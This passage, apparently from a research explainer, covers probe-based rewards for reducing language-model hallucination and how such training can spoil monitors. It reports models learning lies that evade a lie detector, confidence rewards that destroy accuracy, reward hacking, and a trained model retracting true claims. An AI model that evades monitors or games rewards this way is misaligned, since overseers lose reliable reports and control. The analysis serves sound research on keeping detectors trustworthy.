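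Gemma then received each of the 1.14 million rejected claims again, with a note that a grader doubted it, and had to maintain, correct or retract the claim. It maintained 39%, corrected 48% and retracted 13%. Gemma was evidently much better at withdrawing errors than at supplying the missing facts. When Gemini graded the repairs, only 15% of the corrections had fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69% of the retractions had withdrawn the right thing.

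The researchers trained four probes on these labels:

- The localization probe finds where each claim begins and ends.
- The classification probe estimates whether the claim is false.
- The correction probe estimates whether a correction fixes the claim.
- The retraction probe estimates whether a retraction withdraws the right thing.

All but the localization probe are attention-based probes. On held-out claims, the classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94.

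### How a repair earns its reward

At each training step, the model writes long answers, and a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes them. The localization and classification probes run on the copy's activations. For each claim that the classification probe scores at 0.7 or higher, the model writes 32 alternative repairs. The frozen copy then judges the wording of each repair in response to a prompt, and the correction or retraction probe runs on the copy's activations.

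| What the model writes | Reward |
|---|---|
| Illegible, badly formatted or overlong text | −0.2 |
| A repair without substance, or one that doesn't do what its label promises | 0 |
| An acceptable correction | The correction probe's score, kept between 0.1 and 0.95, and no higher than 0.65 if the correction is much less specific than the original claim |
| An acceptable retraction | The retraction probe's score minus λ, kept between 0.1 and 0.95, then multiplied by 0.65 |

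The penalty λ stops the model from retracting everything. It starts at zero and rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the repairs. If their share is 60%, λ grows by 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.04 at that step. With λ at 0.1, a retraction that the probe scores at 0.8 receives a reward of (0.8 − 0.1) × 0.65 ≈ 0.46, while a fully specific correction with the same score receives 0.8. Early in training, the model favoured retraction, the easier option. Of the false claims that the monitor had caught, it successfully retracted about half and fixed fewer than 3% after 60 steps. By step 96, successful retractions had fallen to about 21% and fixes had risen to 10%.

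Training compares each repair with the other 31 for the same claim by subtracting the group's average reward. This partly answers the objection that probes may detect only how obscure or difficult a topic is. A probe that measured only difficulty would give all 32 repairs nearly equal scores, so the model would learn almost nothing from them. The probe could still favour a style of repair, such as "There's no known X; instead, Y", over correct repairs.

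Training ran for 360 steps with 32,768 repairs per step, or about 11.8 million in total. A small KL penalty kept the model close to a reference model. Goodfire replaced this reference with the current model every 192 steps, so for roughly the second half of training the penalty kept the model close to a partly trained version of itself.

Goodfire ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma so that the model being trained could raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations. The reward therefore measures how the original Gemma's activations respond to a piece of text, rather than the trained model's current uncertainty. A conventional reward model similarly scores text with a separate network. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a later Goodfire paper, treats the two kinds of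 reward as versions of the same method.

### Where the 58% comes from

The researchers tested the model on 999 new prompts from the same dataset, and Gemini again counted the false claims. Only the last two rows of the table include repairs. For those rows, the model wrote 32 candidate repairs for each flagged claim, and the system chose one by majority vote on the type of repair and then by probe score.

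| | False claims per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, with repairs placed in the text as it writes | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, after subtracting claims that the repairs resolve | 7.4 | 58% |

The model itself therefore accounts for 10 of the 58 percentage points. These 10 points seem to be a side effect, because the reward applied only to repairs, not directly to the model's first statement of a claim. Another 35 points come from placing repairs in the text, which leads the model to make fewer false claims afterwards. The remaining 13 are the net gain from repairs that correct or retract a specific claim, after subtracting the true claims that repairs damage.

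Without the reinforcement learning, Gemma's hallucinations still fall by about 31% when it runs with the same monitor and writes its own repairs. That is a little over half of the headline reduction. Choosing the best of 32 repairs makes little difference, since the trained model's reduction is still about 57% with one repair per claim. Training therefore adds roughly 25 points in a like-for-like comparison.

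Most of the untrained model's gain comes from the effect of repairs on later text, which reduces its false claims by about a quarter. Goodfire suggests that a repair may remove a false premise before the model builds on it, and may also make the model more cautious in general. The first explanation fits Chakrabarti's finding that false claims tend to follow other false claims. The second seems to matter a lot, because the untrained model resolved only about a fifth of the false claims the monitor caught, yet its later text still improved. Inserting similar expressions of doubt at random points would have tested this.

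At the 0.7 threshold, 85% of the claims the monitor flags are false (precision 0.85), and it catches 56% of all false claims (recall 0.56). Of the false claims it catches, the trained model fixes 22%, correctly retracts 36% and mishandles 42%. An answer still contains about 4.2 false claims that the monitor never flags.

But the number of claims that the monitor would have missed also fell, from about 6.6 per answer in the untrained model to 4.2 in the trained model with repairs. If training had only taught the model to avoid detection, that number should have risen. The drop is evidence of a real improvement, at least by Gemini's grading.

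### True claims that the monitor flags

Training also made the model less likely to stand by true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged, an effect the 58% figure doesn't show. With repairs in the text, the untrained model stood by these claims about 38% of the time. The trained model "corrected" or retracted nearly all of them, about 0.9 per answer.

The reward rules probably explain this. A supposed correction that keeps the original claim gets no reward, while any acceptable correction gets at least 0.1. The repair probes were also trained only on repairs of false claims, so their training data had no examples where the claim should have been left alone.

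Goodfire counts each damaged true claim as a new error, so the 58% already accounts for this damage. The repairs outweigh the damage only because the monitor's precision is high. The trained model resolves about 58% of the false claims that the monitor catches, but damages nearly all of the true claims that the monitor flags. At these rates, the repairs would directly add more errors than they remove if precision fell below about 63%, as it might on unfamiliar subjects.

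A mistaken repair can also derail an answer. In a response about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model first corrected an invented detail. It later wrote that it was "not familiar" with the case, then alternated between discussing it and denying any knowledge of it. The researchers found this kind of breakdown in about 3% of answers.

### What the probes save

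Computing rewards with probes cost about $3,818 over the first 300 training steps. Goodfire estimates that a Gemini judge with web search would have cost $344,064 for the same number of repairs, about 90 times as much, counting only search fees of $35 per thousand requests. These amounts are approximate, since Goodfire's summary gives a cost of roughly $2,500 for the whole training run, less than the figure for rewards alone.

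The comparison also leaves out the cost of the labels needed to train the probes. Checking 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, takes about a million requests, and Gemini also graded some 660,000 repairs. At the same price, with one search per request, all these requests would cost about $58,000. The probes would therefore cut the cost of a single training run by a factor of five or six, and reusing them for many runs would save more.

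Gemma could instead grade its own repairs in words, which would take fewer resources. The researchers had the untrained model write 256 repairs for each flagged claim. Using the probes to choose one fixed or correctly retracted about 34% of the false claims that the monitor had caught, compared with about 22% when using Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. Goodfire concludes that Gemma's activations contain a ranking of the repairs that the model can't express when asked. This fits the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found, but the probes had an advantage because they were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, and Gemma was given none.

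Using the labels directly worked less well. In an early experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on the data for the correction probe, and the share of claims it fixed rose by only 2–4%. They also trained an earlier version on Gemma's own ratings, and it hallucinated more. They didn't repeat either experiment with the final method, so the comparisons are weak.

### Did the model just say less?

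A model can reduce its false claims by making fewer claims. Without repairs in the text, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer and the untrained one 63.6, so making fewer claims doesn't explain the 10-point improvement. With repairs, the count fell to 59.1. False claims fell by more than the total did, so the number of claims that Gemini did not reject rose from about 46 to 49.5. Gemini may have been unable to verify some of those, and Goodfire doesn't count unverifiable claims as hallucinations.

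A model can also avoid errors by being vague. In one case, the model had cited a study by "Weinberg et al. (2010)" that Gemini judged to be misattributed. The repair replaced the citation with a general statement about "numerous studies", and Gemini graded the claim as fixed. To discourage this, vague corrections receive a lower reward than specific ones, but they can still receive as much as 0.65, more than any retraction.

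Rewards that score only the text have a related problem. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a study that reran several such methods, found that one of them, FactGRPO, gave higher rewards to biographies with more true but irrelevant claims. The rewards also disagreed with one another and with benchmarks, and one ranked the original model's answers above those of the model trained with that reward. Goodfire's reward gives no bonus for extra claims, and the steady claim count suggests the model did not pad its answers.

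The model's general abilities seem mostly intact. Its scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks stayed within one point, while its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The maths and reasoning results are less reassuring because, before this training, the model scored only 23.3 on MATH in Goodfire's set-up, compared with the 83.8 that Google reports. The set-up might therefore not detect a loss of mathematical ability. In a blind comparison by Gemini, the trained model's answers won 50.9% of the time. The ten benchmarks don't include a test of short factual questions such as SimpleQA, which would have provided a check with known answers.

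### Do the probes still work on the trained model?

Training on a probe's scores could make the probe useless, for example by changing how the model represents good and bad repairs. To test this, the researchers had the trained model write 32 repairs per claim and used the correction and retraction probes to choose one. They ran the probes first on the trained model's activations and then on those of the original Gemma.

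Using activations from the trained model instead of the original made almost no difference. In one run, the chosen repairs fixed 22.6% of the caught claims with either source. They correctly retracted 32.0% with the trained model's activations and 32.6% with the original's. Goodfire describes this as a test with a single random seed, but its full results list three seeds, all with differences below one percentage point. A company could therefore run the probes on the trained model without also keeping the original in memory.

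On text without repairs, the classification probe also detected false claims almost as well after training as before, catching about 61% compared with 62%. That is less surprising, since Goodfire never rewarded the model for lowering this probe's scores.

The result for the correction and retraction probes is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. It measured only whether the probes still chose equally good repairs, not whether their scores remained calibrated. The model's output probabilities had also changed little, and the frozen copy removed the model's direct incentive to alter its activations. The researchers acknowledge that longer training might change the result, and whether their protection generalizes is disputed.

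A frozen copy can't prevent the model from finding text that scores well without being accurate, but Gemini's grades improved along with the rewards, which is evidence that this didn't happen. With one repair per claim and no repairs placed in the text, the share of caught claims that the model fixed or correctly retracted rose from 17% to 52%. Part of that rise came from the model no longer standing by false claims. That is an improvement, but the same tendency to abandon claims also damages true ones.

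### Gemini as both teacher and examiner

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results, using the same instructions and tools for both. If Gemini tends to reject true but obscure claims, the probes will learn to flag them, the model will learn to retract them, and Gemini will count the retractions as successes. Claude often made this kind of mistake when labelling claims for Obeso and colleagues, so it could be common. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand but don't report how often they agreed with Gemini. Even a modest sample graded by people, or by a model from another company, would make the 58% much more convincing.

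Most of the improvement also depends on running the monitor. A company that deployed the trained model without it would keep only the 10% reduction. In this respect, much of the method works like the output filters that companies already sell. However, it adds corrections and expressions of doubt to the text instead of blocking it, and these changes improve what the model writes next.

No independent team appears to have replicated the result, and later work with probe-based training has mostly addressed other problems. Fel and colleagues use feature rewards to suppress reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, and to make models less harmful. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains models against probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. Neither study tests factual accuracy, so the evidence that feature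 rewards reduce confabulation still comes from tests of one model on one dataset by the company that developed the method.

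## How training can spoil a detector and what protects it

Goodfire's probes still worked after 360 steps of training on their scores, but we can't tell from one run how often that happens. Training spoils a detector if it improves the detector's score without reducing false claims. Suppose a probe flags 140 of a model's 200 false answers before training and only 20 false answers afterward. If the model now gives 60 false answers, most of the improvement is real, although the probe catches a third of them instead of 70%. If the model still gives 200, training has spoiled the probe. The number of flags is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

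### Three ways to train on a probe

Let R(y) be the reward a probe gives to a text y. If the probe reads the model being trained, R also depends on that model's weights, θ. The gradient, the direction in which training should adjust the weights to raise the average reward, then has two parts:

∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇R(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model writes y. The first part makes high-scoring text more likely, and the second changes a text's score without changing the text.

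When a developer passes gradients through the probe, the software calculates how each weight affects the probe's output and adjusts the weights to improve the score. This training acts directly on the activations, so the model can get a better score for an invented dissertation title without changing the title.

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first part, even if the probe reads the model being trained. All the attempts in a group come from the same weights and prompt, so their scores can differ only because their texts differ, and the reward therefore selects text. But each update also changes the activations as a side effect, and if the probe starts to misread them, later rewards will reflect its errors.

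With a probe on a frozen copy, the second part is zero, so changes in the trained model's activations can't affect the score, but changes in its text still can. The frozen copy and its probe assign a fixed score to every possible text, and some of those scores are wrong. If the probe gives good scores to invented titles written in a certain style, training will make that style more common. Even rare mistakes could matter, because Goodfire scored about 11.8 million repairs in its run. If one in 10,000 had been a bad repair with an excellent score, training would have reinforced about 1,180 bad repairs.

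### Drift

A probe can also get worse when the model's training doesn't use it. Its weights fit the hidden states of one version of the model, and any further training, such as training to write better code, changes those states. There is no particular reason to expect this drift to cause more misses than false alarms, whereas rewarding the model for fewer flags favours any change that reduces them.

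A developer can separate the effects of drift and pressure by training a second copy of the model on the same data for the same number of steps, but without the probe in the reward. Suppose the probe's detection rate falls from 70% to 60% in this control copy, and to 30% in the model whose reward included the probe. Drift then explains about 10 of the 40 points lost, and pressure explains the other 30.

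Training also shifts semantic entropy, usually downwards. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) found that most token entropy disappeared within the first 20 steps of GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer with others to the same question. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to preserve variety. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) goes further and argues that overconfidence is built into such training, because an optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct solution. This is too strong, since a model that splits its probability between two correct solutions earns the same reward. Lower entropy does no harm on questions the model gets right, but if its wrong answers also become consistent, semantic entropy stops detecting them.

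### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Some researchers deliberately train models to lower semantic entropy. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced EMPO, a method that needs questions but no correct answers. EMPO samples and groups answers in the same way as semantic entropy, then gives each answer a reward equal to the share of answers in its group. A frozen copy can't protect the measure from this training, because semantic entropy describes the trained model's own answers.

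For ten answers split 7/2/1 among three titles, the rewards are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Training subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives +0.65, −1.38 and −1.79. Training therefore penalises the title that appeared once most strongly, even if it is correct.

EMPO raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on five maths benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, slightly more than training with correct answers did. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, a general Qwen2.5 model of the same size improved from 32.1% to 50.1%. But before EMPO training, that model reached 46.8% when the prompt included five worked examples, so much of the gain may come from learning how to present an answer.

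Zhang, Wu and colleagues also measured the chance that at least one of several attempts is right. EMPO improved this chance for small numbers of attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original model matched and sometimes beat the trained one. They conclude that the training helps the model select reasoning it could already produce. They also warn that the reward can favour confident wrong answers, so they skip questions whose entropy is very high or very low. This excludes the questions on which the model's answers vary most, but not those on which it moderately prefers a wrong answer.

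### How confidence rises without knowledge

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed a reward that gives one point to the most common answer and none to the others, and is closely related to EMPO's. In their idealized model, each full update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by a fixed factor, so the answer that is most common at the start ends up with nearly all the probability.

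Suppose the factor is 2. On question A, the model gives the right title 60% of the time and each of two false titles 20% of the time. On question B, it gives one false title 40% of the time, and the right title and two other false titles 20% of the time each.

| Updates | A: right title | A: entropy (nats) | B: leading false title | B: right title | B: entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.95 | 40% | 20% | 1.33 |
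| 1 | 75% | 0.74 | 57% | 14% | 1.15 |
| 3 | 92% | 0.32 | 84% | 5% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 98% | 0.11 | 96% | 1.5% | 0.23 |

Average accuracy over the two questions rises from 40% to about 50%, although the model has learned no titles. Average entropy falls by 85%, but false answers fall by only about a sixth, and on question B they rise from 80% to 98.5%. The detector also becomes less useful. Ten samples would now all agree 81% of the time on question A and 63% on question B, so both questions would often get the same score of zero.

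EMPO's maths results were good because the most common answer to a maths problem is often right. This may not hold for isolated facts such as birthdays and dissertation titles. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), an overview of such methods, makes the general point that rewarding confidence is useful only while confidence tracks correctness, and that training on this reward can weaken that link.

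### What happened in longer training

He et al. tested five rewards based on a model's own confidence or agreement on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. EMPO was not among them. All five raised accuracy at first and later reduced it. Even with the most stable settings they found, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

They also trained the model on 25 maths problems, one at a time. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, training only made the model more confident in its original answer, right or wrong. But training on problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong still helped the model solve two other problems, and training on small datasets avoided the collapse.

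Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, offer an explanation for the early gains. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on internal feedback and sorted its answers to about 500 maths problems by correctness and format.

| Training steps | Right answer in the required format | Right answer in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

The early improvement came entirely from formatting, and the model then began to lose right answers. (The paper prints 235 for the last entry, but its own subtotals add up to 261.)

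*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme result, from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rewarded for self-certainty. Self-certainty measures how far a model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. Between training steps 30 and 80, its average rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while accuracy on maths problems fell from 73.4% to zero. Self-certainty differs from semantic entropy, since a model can be certain of every token and still vary its answers, but this run shows that a model's confidence can rise even as it loses all accuracy.

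Lu and colleagues propose a more selective reward. An answer earns a point only if it beats most of the other answers on certainty, and the comparison covers both its least and most certain tokens. Average accuracy on 12 benchmarks rose from 39.2% to 45.3% during training. But that run lasted only 115 steps, while He and colleagues' most stable settings failed after roughly 1,000, so the method may only delay the problem.

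Training against known correct answers protects a detector better. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards agreement between answers only when they are right. A wrong answer that agrees with six of nine others gets a calibration reward of about −3.1, while one that agrees with none gets about −0.01 (with the method's clipping constant set to 0.01). This encourages wrong answers to stay varied, and semantic entropy can detect them only if they do. The method requires questions with known answers, and its effect may not extend to other kinds of question.

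### Training with a lie detector

The most detailed test of training with a probe concerns lies. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer is no. A lie here means an answer that contradicts the background information, so the model is always given the truth, unlike a model that confabulates.

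The researchers trained a logistic-regression probe as a lie detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. They simulated labellers who gave an undetected lie 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. They then trained Llama models on the resulting preferences.

With GRPO, the trained models lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, but in only 8% when it caught 95%. DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers instead of the model's own attempts, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

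Given the scoring, indiscriminate lying can't explain the high deception rates. If a detector catches 70% of lies, a random lie earns 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 points on average, compared with 1 for the truth. Lying at random earns more than telling the truth only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. The trained models must therefore have told mostly lies that the detector missed, which the measurements confirm.

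Running the detector on a frozen copy of the original model did not prevent the trained model from telling lies that the detector missed. The developers used the detector only to label data before reinforcement learning began. In one run, it caught 57% of lies during labelling. After training, 93% of the model's answers were lies, and nearly all of these scored below the detector's threshold. The signal had not disappeared completely, because many of the lies still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms.

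The strength of the KL penalty also mattered. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, Cundy and Gleave report that deception fell towards zero as they strengthened the penalty. But *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary published by their organisation, the nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the lowest rate as 25%, down from 95%. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, the penalty made much less difference.

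They recommend using only detectors that catch more than 90% of lies. Their own detector could do that while flagging about 1% of truthful answers. Detectors of false claims are much weaker, and Goodfire's monitor, for example, caught only 56%. But the 90% threshold may not apply directly to confabulation, because the simulated labellers rewarded a successful lie twice as much as the truth.

### The dispute over probe rewards

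FAR.AI's deception team is fairly optimistic that probes can survive reinforcement learning. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) gives two reasons. First, a model's abilities depend on its internal representations. Late training rarely creates entirely new ones, and suppressing existing ones tends to make the model worse. Second, typical training puts less pressure on a model's internal features than on its outputs. The team also reports surprisingly little optimization against probes in its own experiments. But it says "the research is not there yet" for using lie detection in training.

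The second reason is weaker once a probe's score becomes part of the reward, because that is no longer typical training. The first also doesn't transfer easily to confabulation. The team argues that strategic deception probably requires a consistent representation of the truth that the model is hiding, but a model that never stored a dissertation title has no representation of the true title to hide. Representing uncertainty may be just as essential to the model's abilities, but that would need separate evidence.

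Goodfire argues that developers should avoid working against gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights. If one reward favours confident claims and a probe penalizes false ones, a confident false claim that the probe misses gets the reward and avoids the penalty. Training is much less likely to produce evasion if there is only one reward and accurate text is the easiest way to get it. This could explain why Goodfire's results differ so much from those of the lie-detector study. Goodfire's reward gave no extra credit for a false repair that looked true, except where the probes made mistakes. A company that added feature rewards to ordinary preference training might recreate the conflict, since human raters often prefer confident answers.

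The main objection is that reinforcement learning can exploit a probe's mistakes without a gradient through the probe. The model only has to produce an undetected falsehood occasionally and be rewarded for it. A short training run that shows no evasion may have ended before this happened often enough to matter. Cundy and Gleave themselves say that it generally seems unwise to optimize against a monitor, although they expect developers to do it to save money. Models have learned to evade activation monitors in experiments designed to test whether they would.

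The objection seems right about the risk, but it does not show that evasion is inevitable. Cundy and Gleave's models became mostly honest when the detector caught enough lies, even though an undetected lie still earned more reward. The two sides disagree mainly about how long a probe will stay reliable as training gets longer and models get better at finding high-reward text. None of these experiments tests this at the scale of a frontier model.

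### What a KL penalty protects

At its optimum, training with a KL penalty multiplies the odds of one text over another by e^(d/β), where d is the first text's reward minus the second's and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model tells one undetectable lie for every 100 truthful answers, and a lie earns one point more than a truthful answer. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 7.4, so the trained model tells about 7 lies per 100 truthful answers. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and lies outnumber truthful answers by about 220 to 1.

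Real training stops short of this optimum, but the example shows why a weak penalty protects so little. Lu et al. used a β of 0.005 in the run that ended with zero accuracy, and EMPO has no KL penalty at all. He et al. found that changing the penalty or their other settings mostly affected when a model collapsed, not whether it did.

The penalty also doesn't guarantee that a probe will keep working, because it applies to outputs, and two models can give the same output probabilities while having different hidden states. It keeps the model close to the original, which helps only if the original is better than what training would otherwise produce. In the lie-detector study, the original was fairly honest. But if the original already invents dissertation titles, a strong penalty would slow the model's progress towards saying "I don't know".

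### Held-out detectors and refitted probes

If a model has learned to evade a detector used in training, a second detector kept out of training can reveal it. This works better when the two detectors make different mistakes. Suppose training has filled a model's answers with false claims that the first detector misses. A second detector that normally catches 70% of false claims will still catch about 70% of these if its mistakes are independent of the first's, but none if both miss the same claims. Two probes fitted to the same labels and the same layer probably miss many of the same claims. A probe and semantic entropy provide more independent checks on each other, because the probe uses activations and semantic entropy uses sampled answers.

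A held-out detector also loses its independence if developers use it to choose between models. If they train 20 versions and release the one it flags least often, they have selected for a low detector score, even though that score was never part of the reward.

Refitting means training a new probe on the updated model's activations, with new labels. It corrects for drift and helps diagnose what went wrong.

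| Old probe on the trained model | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still detects errors | Detects errors | The detector has survived |
| Misses many errors | Detects errors | The information is still there, but the old probe no longer reads it |
| Misses many errors | Misses many errors | The information has gone, or a simple probe can't extract it |

The second result doesn't show whether drift or pressure caused the failure, so the developer still needs the control copy. If the developer uses the refitted probe in the reward, the model can learn to exploit that probe's mistakes too. A developer who refits repeatedly needs to keep a separate detector out of every round of training.

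### Fresh labels

All of these checks depend on knowing which of the trained model's claims are false. Labels collected before training are not enough, because they describe the earlier model's answers. The developer has to collect new answers from the trained model and check them against outside sources. This must include claims that no detector flagged, because the most important errors to find are the false claims that the detectors missed.

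The sample can be small. With 100 false claims from before training and 100 from after, a fall in the detection rate from 70% to 50% would be about three times the standard error. Gemma made about 17 false claims per long answer in Goodfire's tests, so a dozen answers would contain enough. But false claims in the same answer tend to be related, so it would be safer to spread the sample over several dozen answers on different subjects.

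The fact-checker should also differ from the one that labelled the probe's training data. Otherwise the new labels could contain the same mistakes as the old ones, as may have happened in Goodfire's tests.
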